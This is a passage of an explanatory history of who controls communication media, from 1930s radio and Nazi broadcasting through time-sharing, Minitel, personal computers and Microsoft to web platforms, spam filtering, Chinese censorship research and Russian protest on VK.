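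Moss and Fein reply that Coase misread what lawmakers wanted. Congress talked constantly about scarce frequencies, but it mainly feared that a few owners would gain dangerous political power, which an efficient market wouldn't necessarily prevent. For example, after the Department of Commerce stopped issuing licences in 1925, a newcomer had to buy an existing station, which the *Chicago Tribune* could do but the Chicago Federation of Labor could not.

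Coase was right that enforceable rights to a frequency would have dealt with interference. A station that owned its frequency would also have had less to fear from the government than one on a 60-day licence. But Congress had reason to doubt that a market would spread ownership widely. The licensing system it chose didn't prevent concentration either. At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network, and network stations used 97% of all night-time broadcasting power.

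The networks' contracts with their stations restricted what listeners could hear. In 1939 the Mutual network bought the rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to stations affiliated with NBC and CBS. Those stations had to decline because their contracts barred them from carrying another network's programmes. The Federal Communications Commission restricted such contracts in 1941, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. According to White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*, NBC also had to give up one of its two networks, which became ABC.

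Listeners had some influence over the regulator, but they sometimes used it in the networks' favour. When the first commission tried to limit network programmes on clear channels in 1928, the public protested so strongly that the commission postponed the order.

### Germany before and after January 1933

In Germany, control of radio changed abruptly while listeners kept the same sets. In 1929 the democratic Weimar government began broadcasting political news that favoured it, and the Nazis had little access to radio. After the president appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis could use the transmitters to campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete.

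*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) measured how radio affected the vote before and after that change. German households paid for a radio subscription, so records showed how many listeners each area had. People who could afford a radio may have voted differently anyway, so the study also used signal strength, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz. A stronger signal made listening easier, and its strength varied from place to place for reasons that had less to do with the residents' politics.

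Radio had reduced the Nazi vote before the party controlled it, but was increasing it after five weeks of Nazi control. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.3% of the vote, and without radio their share would have been an estimated 4.1 percentage points or so higher. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, and without radio it would have been about 2.9 points lower. The broadcasts did not bring Hitler to power, since he was already chancellor when they began, and the Nazis were also using the police and street violence against their opponents.

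Radio went on to help the Nazis recruit party members, and later it incited anti-Semitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and that where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced the behaviour they were meant to encourage. The Nazis therefore couldn't persuade every listener, even though they controlled every transmitter. But listeners who rejected the propaganda couldn't broadcast a reply, and soon they couldn't vote against the Nazis either.

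### Radio sets and relief money

American listeners couldn't answer back on the air either, but politicians still needed their votes. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, tested whether this brought them any government money, using a relief programme from the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. The programme distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and reached about 16% of Americans at its peak. The federal government made grants to the states, and governors divided the money among counties. Radio was spreading unevenly at the time, with sets in 63% of homes in New Jersey and 5% in Mississippi.

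Strömberg (1999), in *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, an earlier version of the study, sets out a model of how governors would decide. Two candidates each promise every county a certain amount of spending per person, and the promises must fit within a fixed state budget. Some voters hear the promises and others don't. Each candidate moves money towards the counties where another dollar wins the most votes, until the return is the same everywhere. If the residents of a county are all alike, this happens when

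σ × t × f × u′(z) = λ.

Here σ is the chance that a resident hears the promise, t is the chance that the resident votes, and f measures how likely the resident is to be nearly undecided between the candidates. The term u′(z) is how much the resident values one more dollar when the county already gets z per person, and λ is the votes gained per dollar, which is the same for every county in the state.

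Radio raises σ, the share of people who hear the promise. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much whenever spending doubles. A county where 60% of people hear the promise will then get twice as much per person as an otherwise identical county where 30% do. Radio can also raise turnout, t, since people who know more about the candidates are more likely to vote. The same reasoning applies to past spending, because a governor gains little from a programme if voters don't know whom to thank for it.

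The relief money followed this pattern. After allowing for income, unemployment, education and other differences, a county with ten percentage points more households owning radios received about 6% more relief. An increase of one standard deviation in radio ownership, a measure of how much counties typically differ, raised spending by 11%. About a ninth of the effect came from higher turnout, and the rest came from voters responding to what they heard. Radio had a larger effect in rural counties, where fewer people had a daily newspaper.

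Governors gave less relief to wealthy counties, other things equal. Households with radios were richer than average, so ignoring wealth would understate radio's effect. Some other difference between counties could still partly explain the result.

Radio therefore gave listeners leverage over governors, who could lose their votes to a rival, even though the device could only receive. It gave them no comparable leverage over NBC or CBS. Listeners also gained partly at other people's expense. In the model the state's budget is fixed, so when a governor sends more money to a county with many radios, counties without them get less. Governors also gave a county about 2% less for every extra percentage point of its residents who couldn't read.

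### One priest and thirty-three stations

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression set in. CBS put his programme on its national network in 1930 but dropped it a year later, after he refused to tone down his attacks on the financial elite. He then bought airtime from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936. He could return to the air after CBS dropped him because there were many independent stations to choose from.

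About 30 million people listened to Coughlin every week. He had supported Roosevelt in 1933 under the slogan "Roosevelt or Ruin", but by the 1936 election he was calling the president a liar and backing a third party. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how many votes Roosevelt lost as a result. Hills and mountains weakened Coughlin's signal on its way to some counties. Wang calculated how strong the signal was in each county and how strong it would have been over flat ground, then compared counties with similar flat-ground strength but different actual strength.

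In 1936, a county with one standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin's programme gave Roosevelt a little over two percentage points less of the vote. The effect was larger where more Catholics lived. Exposure to network stations that didn't carry Coughlin had no similar effect, so the cause was probably his programme and not radio in general. Roosevelt still won in a landslide, but the effect persisted in the 1940 and 1944 elections. By the late 1930s Coughlin was openly anti-Semitic and sympathetic to fascism, and cities with more exposure to his programme were more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

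Father Coughlin lost access to radio when the stations acted together. In late 1939 their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, adopted a code that barred controversial subjects from sponsored programmes, and many people believed Coughlin was the target. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and his broadcasts ended in 1940. His listeners still owned radios, but they couldn't keep the programme on the air unless a station agreed to carry it.

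Coughlin could still publish a weekly newspaper until 1942, when the government used the Espionage Act to ban it from the mail. The same year, his Church superiors ordered him to choose between politics and the priesthood. In an interview quoted in PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022), he later claimed that "the people would have supported me" if he had resisted the order, but that he obeyed because "my church had spoken".

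## What changed when people owned computers instead of renting time on them?

In the 1960s, hardly anyone who used a computer owned any part of it, whereas radio listeners in the 1930s had at least owned their sets. Early mainframes cost about $240,000 apiece, according to The Nation's *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, a review of Joy Lisi Rankin's history of American computing. Users generally handed a stack of punched cards to an employee and came back later for the printout. In 1958, Thomas Kurtz, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, took the train to Boston for a few seconds or minutes on a shared machine, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Back to BASIC*, an extract from Rankin's book. If the printout showed an error, he had to wait two weeks to try again.

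### One machine, many terminals

Time-sharing removed most of the wait. The computer worked on one person's job for a fraction of a second, moved on to the next, and returned so quickly that each user seemed to have a private machine. Users typed at terminals connected to the computer by telephone line. *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) describes the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had about 180 terminals in offices, laboratories and a few homes. Each of its two computers could serve up to 30 people at once.

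The system also recorded how much computer time and storage each person used. Group supervisors received a daily report on their members' use and had special commands for setting quotas, admitting new users and changing passwords. MIT could therefore monitor and exclude individual users, which no radio station could do with its listeners. Users still had a good deal of influence over what the system did. They had written more than half of its roughly 100 commands, although an editorial board reviewed a program before it was released to everyone.

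### The computer utility

Many experts expected the public to get computing the way it got electricity, from a large central plant. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) predicted "information utilities" that would serve homes, shops, banks and hospitals. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits Parkhill's 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* with anticipating much of today's cloud industry, including its apparently infinite supply.

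The economic case rested on a rule that Herbert Grosch had proposed in the late 1940s:

computing power = C × (system cost)²

How much computing power a given sum bought depended on the technology of the day, but a buyer who spent twice as much got four times the power. In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) checked whether staff, supplies and other running costs cancelled this advantage. Across 1,039 federal government installations, total expenses rose more slowly than the rent on the machine. By the study's formula, doubling the rent raised total expenses by about 70%. If the larger machine did four times the work, each unit of computing cost 57% less.

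Greenberger thought equipment and programming would require so much investment that one or two giant firms would probably dominate, and that a regulated monopoly might be the best arrangement. The utility could also earn money twice from the same transaction, by processing it and then selling data about it. Fano was less sure about monopoly, because telephone lines already existed, so a second company wouldn't need to build its own network, and competing systems could connect to one another as banks did when they cleared cheques.

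Most computers in use were fairly small, which puzzled Selwyn. Firms wanted a machine under their own control, partly for prestige and partly because they worried about data security or wanted to be first in the queue. They had also written programs that ran on only one type of computer. They paid extra for independence, although Selwyn's analysis of nearly 10,000 machines suggested that they did consider economies of scale.

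Baran (1967) had already noticed a weakness in the forecast in *The Coming Computer Utility*. Computing was getting cheaper so fast that communication had become the main cost of connecting many users to one machine. Suppose a month's work costs $100 on a small private computer and $43 on a large shared one, plus $30 for the telephone line. Sharing saves $27. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper but the line still costs $30, the work costs $10 on the private machine and $34.30 on the shared one. Owning a computer can therefore become cheaper than sharing one even if Grosch's rule continues to hold.

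### Dartmouth's students and PLATO's discussions

Kurtz and his colleague John Kemeny wanted every Dartmouth student to have free access to a computer. Their system began running in 1964, and undergraduates programmed it and did most of the maintenance (Patten, 2018, *Tech-Bro Culture Was Written in the Code*). It came with BASIC, a programming language that beginners could learn in minutes. In 1967 a student at another college needed 50 hours to write a program for scoring ski jumps in FORTRAN, an older language, while a ski instructor wrote a similar program in BASIC in 10 hours.

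Eventually 80% of Dartmouth's students and 40% of its faculty used the system. Between 1967 and 1970 it also reached 18 high schools, which paid only for a terminal and a telephone line. Anyone on the network could write and share programs, and pupils produced games, haiku generators and a program for preparing tax returns. In 1980–81, humanities and social science students used slightly more computer time than science students, according to Dartmouth Library's *The DTSS at Dartmouth (and Beyond)*. Access still depended on belonging to a participating institution, and Dartmouth didn't admit women as students until 1972.

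PLATO, a teaching system at the University of Illinois, became a meeting place almost by accident. In 1973 David Woolley, a 17-year-old student, wrote a program called Notes for reporting faults, and users turned it into a general discussion board. Woolley (1994) records in *PLATO* that people used the system for 10 million hours between September 1978 and May 1985, a third of them in Notes. The main system could serve up to 1,000 people at a time. Users could start their own discussion files and decide who could read or write in them. Institutions and government grants covered most of the costs, and almost all users belonged to an institution, according to Invention & Technology's *Internet Dreams, 1979*. Administrators set the priorities, so they shut off games during peak teaching hours.

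Operators could also remove what people wrote. During the Watergate scandal, a student named Stuart Umpleby started a discussion on PLATO about impeaching President Nixon. Prutzer (2017), in *Don Bitzer*, recounts that the Pentagon contacted Donald Bitzer, PLATO's founder, about two comments that encouraged users to organise, and Bitzer got Umpleby to delete them. The University of Illinois' *PLATO Gave Us The First Digital Public Forum* (2019) adds that officials told Bitzer the White House had threatened PLATO's funding. Because one call to the operator was enough to get the comments removed, the government didn't need to find or punish the author, as Tudor officials had to.

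### Minitel's legal protections

France built a central system, Minitel, for the whole country. In the early 1980s its state telephone administration began giving away Minitel terminals, small screens with keyboards that plugged into the telephone line. The OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998) reports 120,000 terminals in 1983 and almost 6.5 million in 1993, when 14.5 million people could use more than 23,000 services. They looked up telephone numbers, bought train tickets, banked, and flirted in chat rooms.

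Companies ran Minitel services on their own computers, whereas Britain's equivalent, Prestel, kept everything on a mainframe at the post office. A French service could start for as little as 100,000 francs, but the state had to approve each host computer. Newspapers lobbied successfully for a rule that only publishers could use the Kiosk, Minitel's billing system. Entrepreneurs got round it by printing fake newspapers, which people called the "ghost press". According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, the telephone administration collected the users' money, kept a third and passed on the rest. Service providers never learned their customers' names, and the telephone bill gave one total without listing the services used.

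The administration could remove a service only for breaking the law. A provider was entitled to due process and could sue over an arbitrary decision. Greenspun (2018), in *The app ecosystem… circa 1985 (Minitel)*, stresses that the operator couldn't reject legal content just because it disliked the material. Users had some influence too. In 1984, engineers added a feature that saved the last page a person had visited. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, about 3,000 people returned their terminals, and the administration dropped the feature.

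Minitel shows that a central operator can treat people well when the law binds it and the public can embarrass it. Minitel had more trouble keeping up with technology. The OECD blames its proprietary standards, which did little to encourage innovation and left it unable to compete with open systems. Use peaked in 1993, and the service closed in 2012.

Free terminals didn't reach everyone either. People with higher incomes and more education were much more likely to have one. In 1993, about 20% of French homes had a Minitel terminal, while about 23% of American homes had a computer, which they had to buy.

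### A computer for $397

Americans could buy computers because of the microprocessor, which put a computer's central circuits on a single chip. Intel listed its 8080 chip at $360 in 1974, but MITS, a small electronics firm in Albuquerque, negotiated a price of $75. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put MITS's Altair 8800, a $397 kit, on its cover. MITS had hoped to sell a few hundred, but by August it had shipped more than 5,000.

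The basic Altair had no keyboard or screen, and owners entered programs by flipping switches. Hobbyists formed clubs to work out what to do with it. The Homebrew Computer Club first met in a California garage in March 1975, and its members traded parts, circuit diagrams and programs. Bill Gates and Paul Allen, the founders of Microsoft, wrote a version of BASIC for the Altair on a shared computer at Harvard. Club members copied the BASIC tape and passed the copies around. In an open letter in 1976, Gates complained that fewer than 10% of Altair owners had paid for BASIC. He couldn't cut off the people using it without paying, because they had their own working copies.

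Ready-made machines followed in 1977, among them the Apple II at $1,298 and Radio Shack's TRS-80 at $600 with a screen. Two years later, VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, gave office workers a reason to buy an Apple II. They could try out a budget without asking the department that ran the company mainframe. Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc on a time-shared computer at MIT, working at night when the rates were lower.

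Rankin thinks people lost something valuable in this change. Schools in Minnesota had shared a public network on which pupils and teachers wrote programs for one another, and in 1978 the state's educational computing consortium signed a contract with Apple for separate machines. The Nation describes the change as a shift from a state-subsidised commons towards an increasingly profit-driven business. An early Apple II left its owner more isolated than a PLATO user, but nobody at the Pentagon could have had a file on it deleted by making a telephone call.

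### How IBM lost control of its own computer

IBM, the leading maker of mainframes, introduced its Personal Computer in August 1981, starting at $1,565. To get it to market quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system, the software that runs other programs, from Microsoft. It also published a technical manual with the circuit diagrams so other companies could make add-on parts. *Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019) credits this open design with making PCs commonplace.

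A rival could buy nearly all the parts in IBM's PC. The main obstacle was the BIOS, a small program on a chip that lets the operating system communicate with the hardware. IBM printed the BIOS code in its manual but held the copyright, and took legal action against companies that copied it. Copyright protects the wording of a program, but others may write a different program that does the same job. Compaq, a new company in Texas, therefore had one group of engineers study IBM's BIOS and describe what it did. A second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from that description.

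The work cost Compaq about $1 million. Its first computer went on sale in 1983 for $2,995, ran IBM's software, and sold 53,000 units in a year. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies began selling a compatible BIOS to any manufacturer, and dozens of companies entered the market.

In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new line of computers. Their expansion slots didn't accept existing add-on cards and used a patented design that other manufacturers had to license. Nine rivals led by Compaq responded with a slot that accepted the old cards. IBM couldn't force anyone to adopt its design, because customers could buy from the others or keep the machines they had. In 2004 IBM agreed to sell its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

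### Why Microsoft gained what IBM lost

Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers. Each new clone needed a copy, so competition among PC makers brought Microsoft more customers. By the late 1990s manufacturers were shipping about 100 million PCs a year, and Windows ran on at least 95% of those with Intel-compatible processors.

Software developers helped keep the largest operating system dominant. Suppose a specialised program costs $1 million to write for each operating system, one user in 1,000 will buy it, and each sale brings in $50. The program would earn $5 million on a system with 100 million users but only $150,000 on a rival with 3 million, so nobody would write the rival's version. People who need the program then choose the larger system, even if the rival is better in other ways, which attracts still more developers to the larger system.

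The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the case, called this cycle the "applications barrier to entry". In his November 1999 findings, he noted that Windows had more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's OS/2 Warp had about 2,500, even though IBM had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers.

Netscape's web browser threatened the barrier because developers might write programs for the browser, which ran on many operating systems. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows, gave it away, and barred PC makers from removing it. It also rewarded and punished manufacturers individually. IBM, which wouldn't stop promoting rival software, paid more for Windows than Compaq did and got its Windows 95 licence only fifteen minutes before the launch event. Microsoft couldn't shut out an individual PC owner,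 but it could put heavy pressure on the companies that sold PCs.

The court also examined a 1997 Microsoft study that had considered charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but found that $89 would bring in the most revenue. Microsoft chose $89. Its economist argued that a true monopolist would have charged far more. Jackson answered that a company with monopoly power might still keep its price down for a time, for example to enlarge the market. That answer is reasonable, since each new customer strengthened the barrier, but it also means that a low price is poor evidence for or against monopoly power.

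Jackson ordered Microsoft split in two in June 2000. A year later an appeals court unanimously agreed that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly, but rejected some of the other claims. It threw out the break-up and removed Jackson from the case because he had talked to reporters about the case. Under a settlement that took effect in 2002, Microsoft had to offer the 20 largest PC makers uniform licence terms and let them hide its browser. It couldn't retaliate against PC makers that promoted rival software, and it had to disclose technical information that competing programs needed to work with Windows.

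The settlement did more to protect manufacturers than to restore competition. Netscape had already lost most of its users, and Windows kept more than 90% of the PC market for years. Miikkulainen and colleagues think browser innovation stalled until the antitrust case and mobile computing revived it. The case may have made Microsoft more cautious towards later rivals, but its influence is hard to separate from that of phones, where Windows never became dominant.

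### What owners could and couldn't do

PC owners could keep using their machines and software after the company behind them was sold or ended support. Altairs still worked after MITS's founder sold the company in 1977. When Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 98 in 2006, existing copies kept running, though they grew less safe online and fewer new programs supported them. By contrast, Minitel's users lost every service on the same day in 2012.

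Owners also had more privacy, at least until they went online. A supervisor at MIT received daily reports on who had used the computer, while a person writing a letter on an unconnected PC left no record with anyone else. Owners could also install whatever software they liked without an editorial board's approval or a state licence, which many smartphone owners later could not do.

Owning a computer did little to solve the problem of compatibility. Someone who disliked Windows could replace it with Linux for free, but the switching cost in the earlier formula was high, because they might then be unable to run the office's accounting program or open a colleague's files. Buyers also could not negotiate the price of Windows, which most of them paid as part of the price of a new computer. Hardware makers competed, and by the late 1990s a PC far more powerful than IBM's original cost less than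 $1,000. But shortly before releasing Windows 98, Microsoft raised the price that most manufacturers paid for Windows 95 to match that of the new version.

Microsoft later made purchased copies of its software more dependent on the company. Someone who bought a boxed copy of Windows XP in 2001 had 30 days to activate it with Microsoft over the internet or by phone, and might have to activate it again after replacing enough of the computer's parts.

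## How did an open web come to depend on a few companies?

People could own personal computers, but to reach each other they needed a network, which somebody usually controlled. Services on France's Minitel network, for instance, needed the state's approval. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a computer scientist at the European physics laboratory CERN, proposed the World Wide Web, which had no central computer. CERN put its web software in the public domain in April 1993, so anyone could use it without paying or asking permission.

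### Publishing without permission

The web is built on three shared standards. A URL gives each page an address, HTTP defines how a browser requests the page from another computer, and HTML marks up text and links so that any browser can display them. Anyone could write a browser or a server program that followed these standards. Authors could link to a stranger's page without asking, though the link would break if the stranger moved the page.

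Publishers ran their own servers or rented space from a hosting company, often for a few dollars a month. American cable companies stopped many households from running servers at home, but there were plenty of hosts to rent from. A publisher with a domain name, such as example.org, could switch hosts with almost no effort or expense by copying the site to the new host and pointing the name there, and readers would hardly notice. A publisher who kept the files had a working copy that no host could take away. A web author in 1995 could publish without the willing printer, and sometimes the licence, that a Tudor author had needed.

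### Where control built up

As the web grew, people needed search engines to find things, and Google soon handled most searches. A site that drops off Google's first page is still public, but it loses most of the visitors it would have got from Google. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled almost 90% of American queries, and in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones.

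Social networks made publishing even easier, but moved it into the companies' own databases. Email users can write to people on any other provider. Facebook users who move to X can download their old posts, but they can't write to their Facebook friends from X. The large networks can also identify and ban any account.

Google's Chrome has roughly two-thirds of worldwide browser use, and rivals such as Microsoft's Edge run on Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome, so browsers are less varied than they seem. Large sites also moved their hosting to the few cloud companies described earlier. A service built around one company's databases may take months to move to another host, while a simple page takes an afternoon.

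Even a website's domain name depends on the company that registers it. In August 2017 the registrar GoDaddy gave the *Daily Stormer*, a neo-Nazi site, 24 hours to move to another registrar after it mocked a woman killed at a protest in Charlottesville, Virginia. The site moved its name to Google, which cancelled the registration. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that overload them with traffic, then dropped the site. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made that decision personally and told staff that nobody should have such power.

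### Twitter and Reddit raise the price

For years Twitter and Reddit let outside developers fetch and send posts through an API. Developers used it to build phone apps, tools for moderators and services for blind users. Researchers could collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free.

In January 2023 Twitter cut off popular apps such as Tweetbot without warning, then changed its rules to forbid them. In the spring it ended most free access. A basic package cost $100 a month, and the cheapest package for large users reportedly cost $42,000 a month. Many research projects stopped because they had no other source of tweets.

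Reddit announced a price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, so its bill would have been

7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month,

or about $20 million a year. Its developer, Christian Selig, worked out that the average user would cost about $2.50 a month. Some users would have paid that, but Selig had a month's notice and had already sold yearly subscriptions at a lower price. Apollo closed on 30 June.

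Reddit's users had more leverage than most, because unpaid moderators ran its communities. In June 2023, more than 8,000 communities went private for two days in protest. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for disabled users but kept its price, and it told moderators who kept their communities closed that it could replace them. Moderators could stop working, but Reddit controlled the site where they had organised and could reopen the communities without them.

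Reddit also had good reason to complain, because outside apps used its computers without showing its advertisements and AI companies were training models on its users' posts for free. But it could have set different rates for different uses, charging AI companies without imposing the price that closed Apollo.

### Amazon drops Parler

Parler, a social network with light moderation, attracted many American conservatives. After Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon, which hosted Parler, gave it about a day's notice before suspending it. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler couldn't keep up with them. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January, shortly after Apple and Google removed its app from their stores.

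Parler sued Amazon, arguing among other things that its contract required 30 days' notice. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also allowed immediate suspension when a customer broke the rules. American law gives hosts no general duty to accept every customer. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most liability for what users post and for removing material in good faith.

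Amazon had a serious reason to stop hosting Parler, given the threats on the site and the violence that week. But everyone on Parler lost access, including people who had posted nothing objectionable. Like Father Coughlin after CBS dropped him, Parler could come back because another operator would take its business, and it returned in mid-February with a smaller host. By then it had been offline for five weeks, a long time for a social network whose users can go elsewhere in minutes.

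### New rules for ad blockers

An ad blocker is an extension, a small program that a user adds to a browser. It checks each request a page makes and cancels those to known advertising companies. Volunteers maintain EasyList, a public list of what to block, and anyone who dislikes their decisions can copy the list and change it. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

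In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for Chrome extensions. Previously, an extension could inspect each request and decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, an extension has to give Chrome a list of blocking rules to apply, and Google limits how many rules there can be. Google finished disabling the old extensions for ordinary users in 2025. uBlock Origin, one of the most capable blockers, doesn't run in current versions of Chrome, though a reduced version called uBlock Origin Lite does.

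Google argued that the change improved security and speed. Malicious extensions had abused their broad powers, and researchers had found that about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking requests went unused in typical browsing. But extensions can still observe requests with the user's permission, which limits the security benefit. Google also earns most of its money from advertising. Developers disagree about how much blocking ability extensions lost in practice.

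Anyone can still switch to Firefox, where the full uBlock Origin works, or to Brave, which has a built-in blocker. Web standards make switching fairly easy because the same pages open in every browser. But those standards didn't require Google to keep its old extension rules, and one person's move to Firefox doesn't change what Chrome's other users can block.

### Cleaner inboxes and closed meetings

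Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared ad blockers with three other tools that were supposed to act for their users, to draw lessons about AI agents. They found, most clearly in spam filtering, that a tool can get better for each individual while users as a group lose the ability to challenge how it works.

In the late 1990s, volunteers kept public lists of computers that sent spam, and any email operator could use the lists. People argued openly about who belonged on a list and how to get off it. Some lists blocked whole regions or internet providers because of a few offenders.

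From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam through huge networks of hijacked home computers. Large email companies responded with spam filters trained on messages from all their customers. The filters worked much better than the lists, and far less spam now reaches inboxes. But a small business whose newsletters disappear into Gmail's spam folder often can't find out why. M3AAWG, the industry group that coordinates email delivery standards, restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

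Gamba and colleagues identify three conditions that let people challenge such decisions:

- Outsiders can see enough to judge how the tool is working.
- They have somewhere independent to run an alternative.
- Whoever makes the rules has a formal way to hear objections.

Spam filtering lost all three. Ad blocking kept them on Firefox but lost the second in Chrome. The recommendation systems that choose what people see on YouTube or Instagram never had any of them, because the companies held the data and ran the software from the start. YouTube switched from promoting videos that people clicked on to promoting those they watched for longer, which may have reduced misleading titles but also gave YouTube more time to show advertisements.

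European rules required robo-advisers (automated investment services) to document how they assessed customers' tolerance for risk, but the services kept considerable discretion through short questionnaires and default portfolios. In the United States, a financial regulator proposed rules on conflicts of interest in such software, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected.

Parts of this history may have simpler explanations. Better software may have won an arms race against spam, Google may have wanted safer extensions, customers may have chosen the products they liked best, and companies may have captured their regulators. Gamba and colleagues accept that each could explain particular events but argue that none explains the whole pattern. The arms race does seem to explain why filtering moved to companies with more data, but not why those companies had to set standards in private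 or give senders no reasons for their decisions. Gamba and colleagues also acknowledge that their cases can't settle whether better filtering required the loss of public control. They may overstate that loss, since Spamhaus, one of the original volunteer groups, still publishes lists that many email operators use.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one set of recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and its Digital Markets Act requires some of their services to work with competitors'. Early audits found that platforms had done little to give users the required choice of recommendations.

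### What Chinese censors remove

Governments can use the same points of control, and China's does so on the largest scale. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether censors mainly remove criticism of the state or posts that might bring people together to act. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read them, and checked later which were gone. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

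When an event caused a surge of posts, researchers compared the share that censors removed with the usual share for that topic. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, the share rose by 27 percentage points on average for events linked to protest or other collective action, and fell slightly for news and government policies. During the collective-action events, censors removed about 80% of posts, whether they supported or criticised the state. Harsh criticism on other subjects usually stayed up, perhaps because leaders can use it to see which local officials are making people angry.

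This method couldn't detect posts that websites held back before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, submitted different kinds of posts at random and recorded what happened to each. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, mostly by searching for keywords, but this worked poorly and human censors made the important decisions. The results again showed that censors targeted collective action. The team also set up its own website and asked its software supplier how to comply with government rules, and the supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

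Chinese social media had hundreds of operators, but this choice gave users little leverage. The government could fine or close any site that failed to censor, so every site had the same reason to obey. Luther's readers had benefited from having printers under different princes, whereas these sites were all under one government. The posts studied are from 2011, and censorship of criticism may well have become stricter since.

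### Free access that few students used

China also blocks many foreign websites. People can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere, but few do. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what would happen if access were free. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access. For four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and small payments for answering quizzes correctly.

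Nearly half of the students who received only a tool for bypassing censorship never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary from SCCEI. With encouragement, average reading time on the *New York Times* Chinese site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. The students kept reading after the payments ended, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid for access themselves.

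Those students became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted the government less. They were also 64% more likely to plan to study abroad (exit, in Hirschman's terms), but no more likely to plan to protest (voice). Their knowledge didn't spread far. When a student learned about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

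Chen and Yang estimated that censorship could survive even if many more students got free access, but might not survive if they all got the encouragement as well. The estimate assumes that the government wouldn't respond, which seems unlikely. The experiment suggests that access alone can have little effect when people don't know what they are missing.

### Protest on a Russian network

VK, Russia's most popular social network, made it easier for people to act together. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) covers 625 cities, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg, after the fraudulent parliamentary election of December 2011. People protested in 133 of them on the first weekend.

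Cities where people already wanted to protest might also have had more VK users, so the study used the network's origins to separate the two. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 and first invited fellow students at Saint Petersburg State University, whose friends at home then joined early. Some cities happened to send more students there in Durov's years than in earlier or later ones, so they ended up with more VK users for reasons unlikely to have much to do with politics. The study estimated that 10% more VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%.

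VK seems to have increased protests by helping people organise rather than by turning them against the government. Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party more votes, and VK's effect on protests was greater in large cities, where organising is harder. Protests were less common where users were split between VK and Facebook. Having several operators lets people leave one that treats them badly, but organising is easier when everyone uses the same network.

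The size of VK's effect on protests is uncertain. Enikolopov and colleagues' *Online Corrigendum* (2023) disclosed wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the correct coordinates, the cities' distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg were almost perfectly correlated, and the number of students from Durov's years no longer reliably predicted VK use. It did again when the study used driving distances, a sensible change but one made after the problem was known. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests under either method. A simple comparison that doesn't use the student numbers links 10% more VK users to a rise of only about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a protest.

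During the protests, Russia's security service asked Durov to block opposition groups. He refused, arguing that users would move to Facebook and other foreign rivals. The risk of losing users gave VK a commercial reason to protect them, but it couldn't protect Durov from the state. He had to sell his shares in 2014, and the company dismissed him as chief executive later that year.

### Turning off the internet

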